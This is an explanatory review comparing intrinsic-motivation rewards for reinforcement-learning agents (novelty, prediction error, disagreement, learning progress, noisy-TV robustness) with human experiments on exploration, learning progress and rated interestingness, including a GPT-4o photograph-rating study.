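One approach is to base the novelty count only on things the agent can influence. In *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026), an agent shares a grid with butterflies that move at random. Its novelty count covers its own position, its action and the number of butterflies still alive, but not where the butterflies are. According to the paper, the test environments don't require agents to avoid noise actively, so the results can't show how well the approach works. The approach would also have trouble with a television that responds to a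 button, for the same reason that Pathak's features do.

Another approach, random network distillation (RND), gives the agent a fixed neural network with random weights and trains a second network to copy its output. The reward is the copying error, which falls for things the agent has often seen. The fixed network always gives the same output for the same input, so in principle the second network can always learn to copy it. In practice, each new screen of static is a new item to copy. *Beyond Surprise* (Le, Do and colleagues, 2024) tested agents that carried a television around a maze and could watch static at any time. An agent with no curiosity reward scored about 0.85 out of 1, and RND scored lower. The paper's own method, which rewards a surprise only if it differs from earlier surprises, scored 0.9 and was the only curiosity reward tested that beat having none.

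Distraction doesn't always hurt performance so much. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) reports results from a maze of four rooms, one of them noisy. An RND agent spent roughly two to four times as long in the noisy room as an agent that learned by pursuing a given goal, but the noise lowered the RND agent's success rate by only about 11 percent, compared with 8 percent for the other agent.

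A third method trains several models and rewards the agent where they disagree. On random input, all the models should settle on the same average prediction, so disagreement disappears although each model is still wrong every time. Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, compared seven curiosity rewards on three grid-world tasks with a television that responds to the agent's actions. Five dropped to almost no successes. The two that kept working both reward disagreement, and the better of them also deducts whatever the agent's earlier steps would already have told it. (One of the five failures also used disagreement, but multiplied it by a bonus for variety within an episode.)

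Joseph and colleagues describe rewards of this kind as immune to the distraction by design. But in the maze that Le and colleagues built, agents rewarded for disagreement did worse than agents with no curiosity reward. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) measured the share of a simulated car's possible positions and speeds that an agent visited in a valley. Agents rewarded for disagreement visited 91 percent without noise and 61 percent with it. A likely reason is that models agree about noise only after they have seen a lot of it, and until then the television still gives some reward.

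Hou and colleagues propose a version of learning progress. A second network estimates how large the model's error would have been before its latest update, and the reward is that estimate minus the current error. Their agent visited 77 percent of the valley without noise and 67 percent with it, the smallest drop of the seven methods. With Pathak's features, coverage fell from 91 percent to 13 percent. Four of the other methods explored more than theirs when there was no noise.

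The estimate matters because progress measured on a single observation is very noisy. Hou and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that such a measurement can be negative even when the agent has learned something. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, ran into the same difficulty on a grid of 900 cells. Each cell shows the agent a screen of 200 black or white pixels, which is always the same in half the cells and random on every visit in the other half. They train a second network, the critic, to estimate the error that will remain on each cell however much the model learns, and subtract that estimate from the prediction error. The table gives the model's average error on the cells with fixed screens after 35,000 steps, so lower is better.

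| Reward | Error on learnable cells |
|---|---|
| None (random walk) | 2.35 |
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Learning progress, one observation at a time | 2.94 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| RND on the agent's position | 2.22 |
| RND on the screen | 6.84 |
| Prediction error minus the critic's estimate | 1.86 |
| Prediction error minus the true noise level | 1.74 |

A model that predicted mid-grey for every pixel would score 7.07. The agent with the prediction-error reward therefore learned almost nothing about the learnable half of the grid. Rewards based on visit counts or one-step learning progress also did worse than a random walk, although a random walk is a strong baseline on a grid with no walls. Bhaskara and Wang have tested the critic only on this small grid.

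Engineers can evidently build rewards that lead agents to mostly ignore a television, though the best one still varies from test to test. All of these comparisons measure how much the agent explores, how accurate its model becomes or how well it does at a task, and none measures whether people ignore the television.

### Novelty and surprise in people

Hou and colleagues took their idea from a neuroscience finding that people monitor their own learning progress. If this guides people's exploration, a source of randomness shouldn't hold their interest for long. A research group at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, has tested this in two experiments.

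The first separated two things that everyday speech often runs together. Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty is not surprise*, give the example of a fridge that has gone for repair. A person who knew it was going will find the kitchen without it novel but not surprising. Surprise depends on what the person expected after their last action, while novelty depends only on how often they have met a state compared with the others:

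$$\text{novelty}(s) = -\log \frac{N(s)+1}{t+11}$$

Here $N(s)$ is the number of times the person has seen picture $s$, $t$ is the number of pictures they have seen in total, and 11 is the number of different pictures in the experiment. Unlike the count bonus, this measure does not have to fade, because a picture that stays rarer than the rest stays novel even after a hundred viewings.

Twelve participants looked for a goal picture by clicking on one of four disks under each picture. Three of the other ten pictures were traps, whose only exit led back to the start of the path. Clicking at random would have taken about 10,000 clicks, but participants took 118 on average the first time. A novelty-seeking model predicted 51 percent of their clicks during this first search. The best surprise-seeking model predicted 46 percent, and guessing would have predicted 25 percent.

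Although novelty seems to have guided where people went in this task, surprise seems to have affected how quickly they revised what they had learned. Halfway through the experiment, the researchers swapped two pictures without warning. Participants adapted quickly, and the model could match them only if surprising events made it learn faster, by a factor of more than eight for the most surprising ones.

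However, nothing in this environment was random, and people had seen the pictures near the goal least often, so seeking novelty was an excellent strategy. The path also had no branches. Gruaz and colleagues found that their simulated novelty-seekers did poorly in highly branched mazes, and they recommend repeating the experiment in a branching environment before generalising from its results.

### Fifty random pictures

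The second experiment added a source of endless random novelty. Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, used 61 pictures with three disks under each. Six pictures formed a path to three goal pictures, two were traps, and the other 50 made up a random region. At the fourth picture on the path, one disk led to a random picture in that region. From there, two disks led to another random picture in the region, and the third always led back to the path. The researchers made whichever disk a participant first clicked at the fourth picture lead into the random region, so everyone saw it at least once.

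Participants had to reach a goal five times. They knew that there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and that each visit would earn them that goal's value. They didn't know that the path almost always led to the same goal, with a chance of about one in a hundred million of ending up at either of the others. The researchers randomly assigned the value of each participant's likely goal. Of the 63 participants, two did not finish and four took more than three times as long as the rest of their group, which left 57 for the analysis. The likely goal was worth 2 francs for 21 of them, 3 francs for 19 and 4 francs for 17.

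After the first success, participants with 2 francs had good reason to keep looking for a better prize, while those with 4 francs already had the best one and only needed to return to it four more times.

During the first search, participants learned to avoid the traps, but the share of their time spent in the random region rose by about 14 percentage points from the first half to the second. In the four later searches, people with less valuable goals searched for longer and spent more of their time in the random region. Some of the 4-franc participants also kept exploring it, although they could gain no money by doing so.

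The 2-franc group didn't reduce its search from the second episode to the fifth. An agent that cared only about learning more would have searched less once it had worked out what the region was like. The evidence for a flat trend is modest. With 21 people, the data were 3.7 times as likely if there was no trend as if there was one, and they are also compatible with a moderate rise or a slight decline.

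Many participants seem to have understood roughly what the random region was and gone there anyway, rather than simply being lost. When the researchers asked participants afterwards to draw the connections between a set of pictures, at least three quarters drew each link along the path from the traps to the last picture before the goals, and 30 of the 57 drew the whole path correctly. The set also included one picture from the random region and one that nobody had seen before. Twenty-eight percent connected the random picture to the right place on the path, and half of these had never made that jump themselves. Nobody connected the unseen picture to that place.

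### Which reward fits the participants

Modirshanechi and colleagues then compared four models, which all learned to seek money in the same way. Three each added a different intrinsic reward, for novelty, surprise or information gain. The fourth had no intrinsic reward and explored only because it started with optimistic expectations about money. The researchers fitted each model to two thirds of the participants and tested it on the remaining third, repeating this so that each third was used once for testing.

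Novelty came first by a wide margin and best described most participants. Information gain came second. The top of the ranking was the same in all three groups, which suggests that the prospect of more money changed how much people explored but not what attracted them. The researchers also simulated people with each fitted model and compared 43 statistics of the simulated behaviour with the real data. Novelty was again the closest, although surprise and information gain also roughly reproduced several of the main patterns.

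The formula for novelty makes it fairly clear why this model keeps returning to the random region. If someone has spent half their time there and half among the other eight pictures, each of the 50 random pictures makes up 1 percent of what they have seen and has a novelty of 6.6 bits. Each of the other eight makes up 6.25 percent and has a novelty of 4 bits. At these proportions, the gap is the same after a thousand clicks or a million. It closes only when all 58 pictures are equally familiar, and by then the person is spending 86 percent of their time (50/58) in the random region.

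Information gain fades, but it would fade slowly here. The region contains 101 disks with random results (counting the one that leads into it), and a learner who treated each disk separately would need a long time to learn the odds for all of them. Persistent searching over four episodes is therefore weak evidence against information gain, and the evidence must come mainly from the model comparison. That comparison does seem able to distinguish the models, since the researchers' method always identified the right one when they generated artificial data from each model in turn.

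The novelty model won the comparison but didn't fit people's clicks well. The model, which has 27 adjustable parameters, predicted a little over 40 percent of clicks in the first episode, when guessing would give 33 percent, and over 60 percent in the last. Modirshanechi and colleagues call their models tools for summarising data and don't claim that the novelty model describes what went on in people's heads.

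### A defective reward that describes people

Visit counts did badly on Bhaskara and Wang's grid because an agent that counts visits spends much of its time on cells where it can learn nothing. Information gain doesn't have this problem, but in the Lausanne experiment it described people less well than a close relative of visit counts did. Prediction error, the reward most vulnerable to the television, was the best predictor of how interesting people rated physical scenes. Changing a reward so that the agent learns a more accurate model may therefore make the reward a worse description of people.

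Whether novelty-seeking is a defect depends on the purpose of exploring. An agent learning an unchanging world wastes its time on a source of endless random novelty. But Gruaz and colleagues point out that in a changing world it helps to keep revisiting every part, and in their simulations novelty was the best reward for this. An equal mixture of novelty and information gain came close to the best on every measure they used. People live in a changing world and may well have brought habits from it into the laboratory.

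The result also seems to conflict with common experience, since hardly anybody watches static for fun. Modirshanechi and colleagues answer that their participants were doing something more like changing channels than watching static, because every click brought a new picture. They compare this to endless scrolling on social media.

This fits the novelty formula only with an assumption about how people sort what they see. If screens are compared exactly, every screen of static is new, so a novelty-seeker should keep watching it. A person presumably sees the same thing each time, so the novelty is gone within seconds. The 50 pictures in the experiment were easy to tell apart, so each one stayed rare. Herrmann and Schmidhuber's complaint that rarity depends on how a model groups states also applies here. Novelty may match people's behaviour only when it is measured using people's own categories,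 which the formula doesn't supply.

It is harder to say what the experiment shows about interest. Someone who has lost their keys will search the drawers they haven't tried without finding drawers interesting. The 2-franc participants similarly knew that two better prizes existed, and the random region was the largest place they hadn't fully searched. Modirshanechi and colleagues agree that it made economic sense for this group to keep looking, and object only to how much of the search took place in the random region. They also leave open whether people explore in the same way when there is nothing to win.

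People in the 4-franc group came closer to choosing freely, because they had no financial reason to explore. But there were only 17 of them, and only some went on exploring. Extra clicks took nothing but time, so even slight boredom with the usual route could have been enough to prompt them. The researchers recorded where people went and what they remembered, but report no ratings of how interesting anyone found the pictures.

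## Whether people choose activities by learning progress

The Lausanne comparison did not include learning progress, the reward for getting better at an activity. To test whether it guides people, psychologists have let them choose among several small games.

### Three learnable games and a random one

Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) ran the largest of these experiments, reported in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*. They recruited 400 people online and paid each a dollar regardless of score. On every turn, a player picked a family of cartoon monsters, saw one of its members, guessed which of two foods it liked, and immediately found out whether the guess was right. Each family was a separate game.

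In the easiest family, the monsters differed in one feature, such as the size of a flame, and that feature determined what they ate. Monsters in the second family also differed in a feature that didn't affect what they ate. In the third, the food depended on a combination of two features. In the fourth, the computer chose the food at random every time, so there was nothing to learn.

The researchers excluded 18 people who mostly gave the same answer regardless of the monster, which left 382. Everyone played each game 15 times and then had 250 turns to play whichever games they liked. The researchers told 196 of them to learn as much as possible about all four families and to expect a test. The other 186 had no goal except to finish their turns.

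| Game | Told to expect a test | Given no goal |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 20.6 | 33.0 |
| One feature, plus an irrelevant one | 19.3 | 21.4 |
| Two features combined | 23.2 | 22.2 |
| Random | 36.9 | 23.4 |

(Figures are percentages of the free turns.)

Neither group's choices look much like those of an agent rewarded for learning progress. Such an agent would soon drop the easiest game, which was the favourite of the group with no goal, and would eventually drop the random game, where the other group spent the most time. The second group had a sensible reason to stay, because they expected questions on all four families and nobody had told them that one was random. They got stuck on randomness in roughly the same way as the agents with a television, but they did so because they were trying to learn.

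Individual players varied a lot around these averages. Ten and colleagues counted a game as mastered when a player got 13 out of 15 guesses right. Among people expecting a test, 45 percent mastered all three learnable games, compared with 28 percent of those with no goal. That 28 percent also preferred the harder games, much as the test group did.

### What learning progress adds to the predictions

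To find out what guided individual choices, Ten and colleagues assumed that each game $i$ has a value for the player at turn $t$:

$$U_{i,t} = w_{PC}\,PC_{i,t} + w_{LP}\,LP_{i,t}$$

$PC$ is the share of correct guesses over the player's last 15 turns at that game. $LP$, the learning progress, is the difference between the shares correct in the first ten and last nine of those turns, ignoring the sign. Someone who got five of the first ten right and eight of the last nine has a learning progress of 0.39. The higher a game's value, the more likely the player is to choose it. The researchers fitted the two weights separately for each person, along with a number for how consistently that person chose the highest-value game. They left out 17 people who had not mastered any game.

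The models were compared by AIC, a score that measures how badly a model predicts the choices and adds two points for every adjustable number, so lower is better. Guessing at random scores 693. The model with both percent correct and learning progress averaged 492, which means it gave the game a person chose a probability of about 38 percent, against 25 percent for guessing. It beat each person's next-best model by about 22 points on average, so adding learning progress to percent correct improved the score by at least that much. Per choice, 22 points is a small gain, roughly the difference between 36 and 38 percent. The two-part model was the best for nearly three quarters of participants, but it led by at least two points for only about 60 percent.

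The fitted weights make the result less clear. Ten and colleagues rescaled each person's pair of weights so that neither could exceed 1 in size. The average weight on percent correct was 0.26 for people with no goal and −0.23 for people expecting a test. The instructions therefore turned a mild preference for games that people got right into a mild preference for games they got wrong, which resembles a prediction-error reward. The average weight on learning progress was close to zero in both groups, at 0.08 for people with no goal and 0.06 for people expecting a test.

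Individual weights on learning progress varied so widely around those averages that at least one person in six must have had a negative weight, and probably many more did. A negative weight describes someone who avoids games on which their performance is changing, but it also improves the model's predictions. The better fit therefore shows that learning progress helps to predict people's choices, but not that they seek it.

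Ten and colleagues also compared people whose choices depended mainly on seeking learning progress with people who mainly sought games they got wrong. The progress-seekers spent less time on the random game, and 64 percent of them mastered all three learnable games, compared with 35 percent of the others. The theory predicts this, but the researchers sorted people by the same choices that determined how much practice they got.

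Ignoring the sign also means that the random game appears to offer more learning progress than a mastered one. A player who guesses at the random game gets half the answers right in the long run, but the two shares will differ by about 14 percentage points on average through luck alone. On a game that the player has mastered perfectly, the difference is zero. Hou and colleagues encountered the same problem in artificial agents.

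In *Intrinsic Rewards in Human Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, Ten, Gottlieb and Oudeyer (2021) reanalyzed data from the group with no goal. They fitted the length of each person's memory instead of fixing it at 15 turns, and added one term for how variable the feedback was and another for how much that variability was changing. They tried all 16 combinations of the four terms. The combination that most often performed best included percent correct and both kinds of change, and models with three or four terms generally did better than simpler ones. Among the 30 best learners, two of the measures of progress stayed low on the random game, as they should, but the original measure did not.

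### Ratings of interest

After the free turns, participants rated the games on several qualities, including how interesting they were. These ratings come closest to showing whether learning progress tracks interest, but Ten and colleagues discuss them only briefly. The two groups gave similar ratings, and many people with no goal reported interest in proportion to the time they had spent on each game.

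That is some support for using free choice as a measure of interest. It is weaker evidence that people choose by learning progress, since the group with no goal spent the most time on the easiest game, which would soon have had little left to teach them. Participants also gave their ratings at the end, and someone who has just chosen a game a hundred times may conclude that it must have been interesting. The article does not compare rated interest with learning progress, which would be a more direct test.

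### When people leave and what they pick next

People choosing an activity must decide when to stop the current one and what to do instead. Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2022), in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, separated these decisions with a hide-and-seek game. Three cartoon characters took turns hiding behind a long hedge, and 55 students guessed where the character they had chosen would reappear. One character reappeared at widely scattered positions, another stayed close to one location but that location often changed, and the third was intermediate in both respects. Players could switch characters at any time and received no reward for guessing well.

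Learning progress here was the fall in a player's error from one guess to the next, as estimated by a model of the player's beliefs. Players were less likely to leave a character when they were making more progress. An increase of one standard deviation in progress multiplied the odds of leaving by 0.88, which would lower a 20 percent chance of leaving to 18 percent. Novelty had no clear effect on leaving.

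Novelty had a much larger effect than expected progress on what players chose next. A one-standard-deviation advantage in novelty multiplied the odds of choosing a character by 2.39, while the same advantage in expected progress multiplied them by 1.27. Between two otherwise equal characters, players would choose the more novel one 71% of the time and the one with more expected progress 56% of the time. The effect of novelty weakened as the game went on.

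Both measures of progress depend heavily on the latest guess. If a player misses badly by chance, progress turns negative, so a habit of leaving after a bad miss would look like sensitivity to learning progress. Expected progress is the latest error minus the error the player should expect next time. The same miss raises it, because the next guess will probably be better even if the player learns nothing.

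The researchers partly addressed this in *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024). They gave a touchscreen version of the game to 102 children and analysed data from 87. Most of those excluded had not played enough with every character. This time the researchers included the size of the error as a separate influence and found that it had no effect on either decision. When the children switched, the odds of choosing a character were multiplied by 1.34 for novelty and by 1.42 for expected progress. The estimate for expected progress is imprecise, with a 95 percent interval from 1.02 to 1.99.

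As a group, the children did not get better at the game. Those who improved were more likely to leave when their progress was low, as the theory predicts, but those who did worse were more likely to leave when their progress was high. One sentence in the results gives the opposite direction for the second group, but the coefficients and the discussion match the direction given here. The researchers suggest that familiar characters may have attracted some children because the children felt in control of them.

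Adults also differ from one another. In *Autistic traits foster effective curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Koolen and colleagues, 2024), 70 students and recent students played a similar game with four animals in each of three settings. Everyone tended to pick the more novel animals. Only those who described themselves as relatively insistent on sameness were drawn to animals on which they expected to make progress. The rest preferred animals on which they expected to make smaller errors. When the researchers grouped people by a parent's description instead, neither group showed a clear effect of expected progress, but far fewer people had a parent's report.

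The researchers discarded all settings after the point where a participant reported being bored, which removed at least a third of the game for 44 of the 70 participants. They wanted to study intrinsic motivation and reasoned that bored people no longer have it. But this also removed the data that could show what people do when they lose interest in a game they could still learn from.

### Two meanings of progress

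The monster and hide-and-seek experiments measure progress differently. If a player who has mastered a game starts making mistakes, the measure that ignores the sign rises, which predicts that the player will stay, while the signed measure falls, which predicts that the player will leave. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue for ignoring the sign because agents and people both need to explore when a familiar task changes. They cite an arithmetic experiment in which this version explained people's behaviour better, but they also point out that no single formula is standard. Evidence for one version therefore doesn't necessarily support the other, and few experiments have compared them on the same task.

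### Progress that people could not judge

An older experiment by some of the same researchers found no sign that people chose activities by learning progress. In *The effects of task difficulty, novelty and the size of the search* (Baranes, Oudeyer and Gottlieb, 2014), 52 people played games in which they pressed a key each time a moving dot crossed a line, and they chose the speed of each game. They started with slow games and moved on to faster ones, and most also tried the fastest, in which they caught only about one dot in ten.

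At the end of the experiment, players who had chosen among 64 speeds rated how much they had improved at five of the games. Their ratings barely correlated with their actual improvement (0.10) or with how often they had chosen each game (−0.06). The ratings did correlate with average success (0.58), so players seem to have mistaken doing well for getting better. Baranes and colleagues point out that improvement was slow in this task, which would make it hard to notice. Learning progress might guide choices better when people learn quickly and can tell that they are learning.

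### Enjoyment in commercial games

Data from real video games cover far more people but measure learning less directly. In *Leveling up fun*, Brändle, Wu and Schulz analysed about 1.8 million votes on player-built levels from a puzzle game, a racing game and Super Mario Maker. In all three, players tended to prefer levels of intermediate difficulty, where a player usually has the most to learn. In Super Mario Maker, however, they also liked very easy levels, and gave higher ratings to levels that were about as hard as their creators had indicated.

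Difficulty is only a proxy for learning progress in these data, so Brändle and colleagues ran two controlled experiments in which they could estimate progress by simulation. In one, people guessed numbers from a series of machines, and could move on from a machine or ignore the task without losing any pay. They spent longer on machines that offered more progress, and the match between expected and actual difficulty also mattered. In the other, people uncovered numbers on a grid. They stayed longer where they could learn more and also where the numbers were higher, although the points had no use outside the game.

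Brändle and colleagues also cite a preregistered study that suppressed learning progress by adjusting the difficulty during play. It found no relationship between enjoyment and how well the difficulty matched the player's skill. This suggests that people like intermediate difficulty because they make progress there, although failing to find a relationship is weak evidence that none exists.

### A menu chosen by the experimenters

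Together, the experiments make it likely that learning progress influences what people choose, though usually modestly and alongside novelty, difficulty and success. In a doctoral thesis, Ten (2022) called for other researchers to repeat the monster experiment.

A replication would still leave open how closely learning progress tracks interest, because the experimenters decided what people could choose from. The monster players had to finish 250 turns, so even someone who found all four families dull had to keep picking one. Their choices show which family they preferred to the other three, but not whether they found it interesting.

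Each learnable family also had only one rule. Once players knew it, learning progress and any curiosity about the rule ended at the same time, so the experiment could not separate their effects. A fifth family that switched to a new, equally simple rule every 20 turns would have made this possible. An agent rewarded for learning progress could have stayed with that family for all 250 turns, whereas people might have tired of it after the third or fourth rule.

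## People's ratings of physical scenes compared with curiosity formulas

Researchers at Stanford and UC San Diego have asked people how interesting they find simple physical scenes, rather than inferring interest from how people spend their time. Such scenes suit curiosity formulas because a model that learns to predict how objects move can compute a curiosity reward for every scene that people rate.

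### Towers and dropped toys

In the first study, *Measuring and predicting variation in the interestingness of physical structures* (2021), Holdaway, Bear and colleagues asked 25 adults to rate photographs of "cool" towers that 50 children had built from plastic blocks. Each extra block raised a tower's rating by about 0.4 points on a scale from 1 to 5. In a second experiment, 74 adults rated 144 computer-generated images of towers with two, four or eight cubes. Height again mattered most, but people also preferred towers whose blocks were out of line. Colour and camera angle made no difference.

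This fits poorly with a prediction-error reward, because a standing tower doesn't move, so a model can predict it easily and the reward should be close to zero. Holdaway and colleagues point out that no curious agent had yet built anything elaborate out of blocks. They think the cause could be technical, or the formulas could be wrong.

To measure what might have happened rather than what did, they made 25 copies of each tower, gave every block an even chance of a random sideways push, and simulated whether each copy fell over. The share of copies that fell accounted for 83 percent of the variation in average ratings. Tall towers presumably fall more easily, so part of this again reflects height, but the measure improved on a model that already included height and alignment. *Invariant representation of physical stability in the human brain* reports that people also rated unstable scenes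 as more interesting than stable ones in a small test with 11 participants.

People's choices about dropping toys were much harder to predict. Kachergis, Radwan and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting children's and adults' preferences in physical interactions via physics simulation*, asked 155 adults and 66 children which of two toys they would drop a third toy on to make something interesting happen. When one of the two could catch and hold the falling toy, as a bowl can hold a ball, adults chose it 87 percent of the time and children 68 percent. The researchers simulated each drop 250 times and measured features such as how far the toys travelled and how long they kept moving. Adults agreed closely with one another, so their choices were not random, but no feature correlated with those choices at more than 0.33 across all the trials.

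Many participants probably had the goal of getting one toy to land inside another. The simulation didn't distinguish landing inside a toy from landing on top of it.

### Twelve hundred clips

A measure that works for towers may fail for other scenes. In *Measuring and Modeling Physical Intrinsic Motivation*, Martinez, Binder and colleagues (2023) tested several curiosity rewards on eight kinds of simulated scene (Collide, Contain, Dominoes, Drape, Drop, Link, Roll and Support), with 150 video clips of each. Participants saw the first frame for two seconds, watched the clip, and rated how interesting it was from 1 to 5.

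The researchers recruited 1,800 people online and report an average of 32 ratings per clip. If everyone had rated 150 clips, the average would have been 225, and Martinez and colleagues don't explain the difference. Average ratings from random halves of the raters had a correlation of 0.935, which the researchers use as the noise ceiling. They excluded anyone who never gave a 1 or never gave a 5, including people who found none of the clips extremely interesting. This makes the ratings a poor guide to how interesting people found the clips overall, though they can still show which clips people preferred.

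To compute the rewards, the researchers used DPINet, a neural network that treats objects as clouds of particles and predicts where each particle will go next. They chose it because, of the models that earlier work had compared, its predictions were the most like people's. It learned from 2,000 other clips of each kind, and received the exact position and speed of every particle, so it didn't have to interpret a picture. With $s_{t+k}$ as the state of the scene $k$ steps after time $t$, and $\hat s_{t+k}$ as the model's prediction of it, the rewards at each step were:

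- **Prediction error**, which Martinez and colleagues call adversarial reward: the mean squared difference between $\hat s_{t+k}$ and $s_{t+k}$, for predictions one to four steps ahead.
- **Disagreement**: the variance between the predictions of three copies of the model that started training from different random weights.
- **Learning progress**: the prediction error of an earlier version of the model minus that of the current one, with 50,000 training steps between them.
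- **Novelty**: the copying error from random network distillation, which doesn't depend on predicting the physics.

A clip's score was the sum of its rewards across all steps. "Adversarial" fits agents like the one Haber, Mrowca and colleagues built, in which one network predicts what will happen and another learns where the first makes errors.

Scoring fixed clips has the advantage of testing a curiosity formula separately from an agent's ability to plan. If an agent used the formula to choose its actions but planned badly, even a good formula could look like a poor match for people.

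### Surprise, or a lot going on

Prediction error matched the ratings best. Its correlation with them averaged 0.360 over the eight kinds of scene, which is 39 percent of the noise ceiling of 0.935. A correlation of 0.360 accounts for 13 percent of the variation in ratings between clips, while one at the ceiling would account for 87 percent. People agreed about which clips were interesting, but prediction error doesn't account for most of that agreement.

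Martinez and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that people are partly seeking information, but their own comparison gives some reason to doubt this. They order the rewards by how directly each one rewards improvement in the model, from simple scene features through novelty, prediction error and disagreement to learning progress. If people had rated clips by how much they could learn from them, learning progress should have matched their ratings best, but the best match was a reward in the middle of the range.

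However, this was a weak test of learning progress. The correlation between learning progress and the ratings changed sign depending on how long the model had trained, while the correlation for prediction error hardly changed after the first 100,000 of a million training steps. Learning progress depends on what the learner already knows, and it isn't clear which stage of training corresponds to an adult with decades of experience of falling objects.

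The researchers also tried simple features that need no physics model, such as the objects' positions and speeds, the number of objects and the number of collisions. Several of these did no better than chance. A weighted combination of all of them reached a correlation of 0.51, well above prediction error alone, but its correlations on the Drop and Drape clips were small or negative. Prediction error went with higher ratings in all eight kinds of scene, while the same simple feature could go with high ratings in one kind and low ratings in another.

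The comparison between 0.51 and 0.360 isn't quite fair, because the researchers fitted the features' weights to human ratings but did not fit prediction error to them. A combination of the four learned rewards generalized across scenes better than the features did, but it was also below the ceiling.

The number of collisions improved the match with people's ratings more than any other measure that Martinez and colleagues paired with prediction error, particularly for dominoes. The researchers suggest that people sometimes found a clip interesting because a lot was happening, whether or not it taught them anything. They leave open whether this is a basic part of human curiosity or a side effect of letting people watch but not touch anything.

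Prediction error may partly measure activity. The errors are distances added up over the clip, so a scene full of fast-moving objects leaves more room for error than a ball rolling to a stop. Comparing clips with equal amounts of motion would help separate surprise from activity, but Martinez and colleagues report no such comparison.

The clips also showed only toy-like objects obeying ordinary physics. None contained the pure randomness that traps agents rewarded for prediction error, so the positive correlation may not hold for scenes that maximise that error.

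### Photographs and GPT-4o

Models trained on material that people have made offer a very different kind of predictor. In *Visual Interestingness Decoded*, Abdullahu and Grabner (2025) tested whether GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that newer models have since surpassed, agrees with people about which photographs are interesting. They first asked five people about each of 1,000 pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, "Is this image interesting to you?" Both the people and the model almost always answered yes.

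The source of the pictures probably contributed to this. They came from a collection that the same researchers had assembled for an earlier study, using only pictures that Flickr users had marked as favourites.

The researchers then showed people 2,500 pairs of photographs and asked which photograph in each pair was more interesting to them. They collected five answers per pair, at a cent per answer. At least four of the five people agreed on 56 percent of the pairs, compared with the 37.5 percent expected by chance. The researchers also asked GPT-4o nearly the same question, without the words "to you", and showed it each pair in both orders. In 36 percent of the pairs, it chose the second picture both times, and the researchers discarded those pairs.

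On the remaining 1,599 pairs, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of people 66.2 percent of the time. It agreed 73.8 percent of the time when at least four of the five people had chosen the same answer, and 56.5 percent when they had split three to two. A three-to-two majority could easily reverse with five different people, so no predictor could do very well on those pairs.

Abdullahu and Grabner compared other predictors on the pairs where people agreed.

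| Predictor | Agreement with people | Agreement with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.8 | |
| Breadth of appeal on Flickr | 69.6 | 67.6 |
| Model of photographic beauty | 68.3 | 75.1 |
| Number of comments | 68.0 | 74.8 |
| Number of favourites | 66.4 | 74.0 |
| Number of views | 61.7 | 63.9 |
| Model of memorability | 35.5 | 39.1 |

(Figures are percentages of pairs; guessing would give 50.)

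GPT-4o did best, but it led a model that only scores beauty by less than six points. Its choices also matched the beauty model's slightly more often than they matched people's, so the photographs it rates as interesting may be close to those that are pretty or popular. People usually preferred the photograph that the memorability model ranked lower. *The Interestingness of Images* (Gygli, Grabner and colleagues, 2013) found that people's interest in an image correlates with whether they expect to remember it, but not with whether they do remember it.

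People and GPT-4o mostly agreed about birds, flowers and landscapes, and disagreed most about musicians on stage. In one pair, all five people chose a bird, while GPT-4o chose what looked like an insect but was a metal sculpture. Abdullahu and Grabner suspect that people hadn't looked closely enough to notice.

These figures describe majority taste, but individual taste varies a great deal. The earlier study, *Commonly Interesting Images* (Abdullahu and Grabner, 2024), sorted about 500,000 favourites from 2,337 Flickr users into 119 categories. About 65 percent of users had liked something in the top category, which was mostly landscapes and sunsets, and 14 percent had liked a picture of *Star Wars* figurines. GPT-4o did not reproduce such differences when the researchers told it to answer as a man or a woman, from North America or Africa, in one of two age groups. Its choices on the 116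 usable pairs were the same for all eight combinations.

### Learning from people and learning from physics

The results for GPT-4o and prediction error are closer than they look. If scores and ratings both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.36 means that prediction error would pick the higher-rated of two clips of the same kind about 62 percent of the time. GPT-4o reached 66 percent on pairs of photographs, where the human ratings were noisier because each pair had only five raters. Neither study tested the other's kind of predictor, so they offer no comparison on the same material.

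Agreement with people's ratings also means something different for GPT-4o than for DPINet. GPT-4o's training data include a vast amount of text and pictures that people have put online, so its success shows that what people publish reflects their tastes. DPINet learned only from moving particles, so a close match between its errors and the ratings would have been evidence about why people find a scene interesting. A high correlation alone would not have been conclusive because, as *Special and General Computational Aesthetics* (2026) cautions, predicting people's judgements doesn't explain how perception, emotion and memory produce them. But prediction error is at least a possible cause of people's interest, which other experiments can test.

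A formula can also score a scene unlike anything people have described, where a model trained on human material has to extrapolate. But a formula based on physics can't account for what things mean to people. For example, one rater gave "Love Ferraris!" as the reason for choosing one of two photographs.

There is also little reason to expect surprise alone to explain interest in photographs. Landscapes got the highest interest ratings in an experiment by Gardezi, Fung and colleagues (2021), *What Makes an Image Interesting and How Can We Explain It*, and most landscapes aren't very surprising. *Beauty is in the ELBO of the Beholder* (2026) describes some recent models of aesthetic value that combine expected learning progress with how easily a viewer can process the picture, which prediction error doesn't reward.

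### One look at each scene

All the participants in the clip and photograph studies only viewed scenes, while curiosity rewards are supposed to guide action. In *Intuitive Experimentation in the Physical World*, participants who could move simulated objects around drew more accurate conclusions about them than people who only watched. *Children's active physical learning is as effective and goal-targeted as adults'* (2022) reports the same advantage in an experiment with 101 children and 24 adults. People who could set up their own scenes might choose some that they would rate as dull in a video, such as pushing two blocks together to find out which is heavier.

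Infants who have seen a ball appear to roll through a solid wall tend to choose that ball to play with afterwards, according to research cited in *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain*. So people's ratings of clips may give some indication of what they would explore, but nobody has checked this for the scenes that Martinez and colleagues used.

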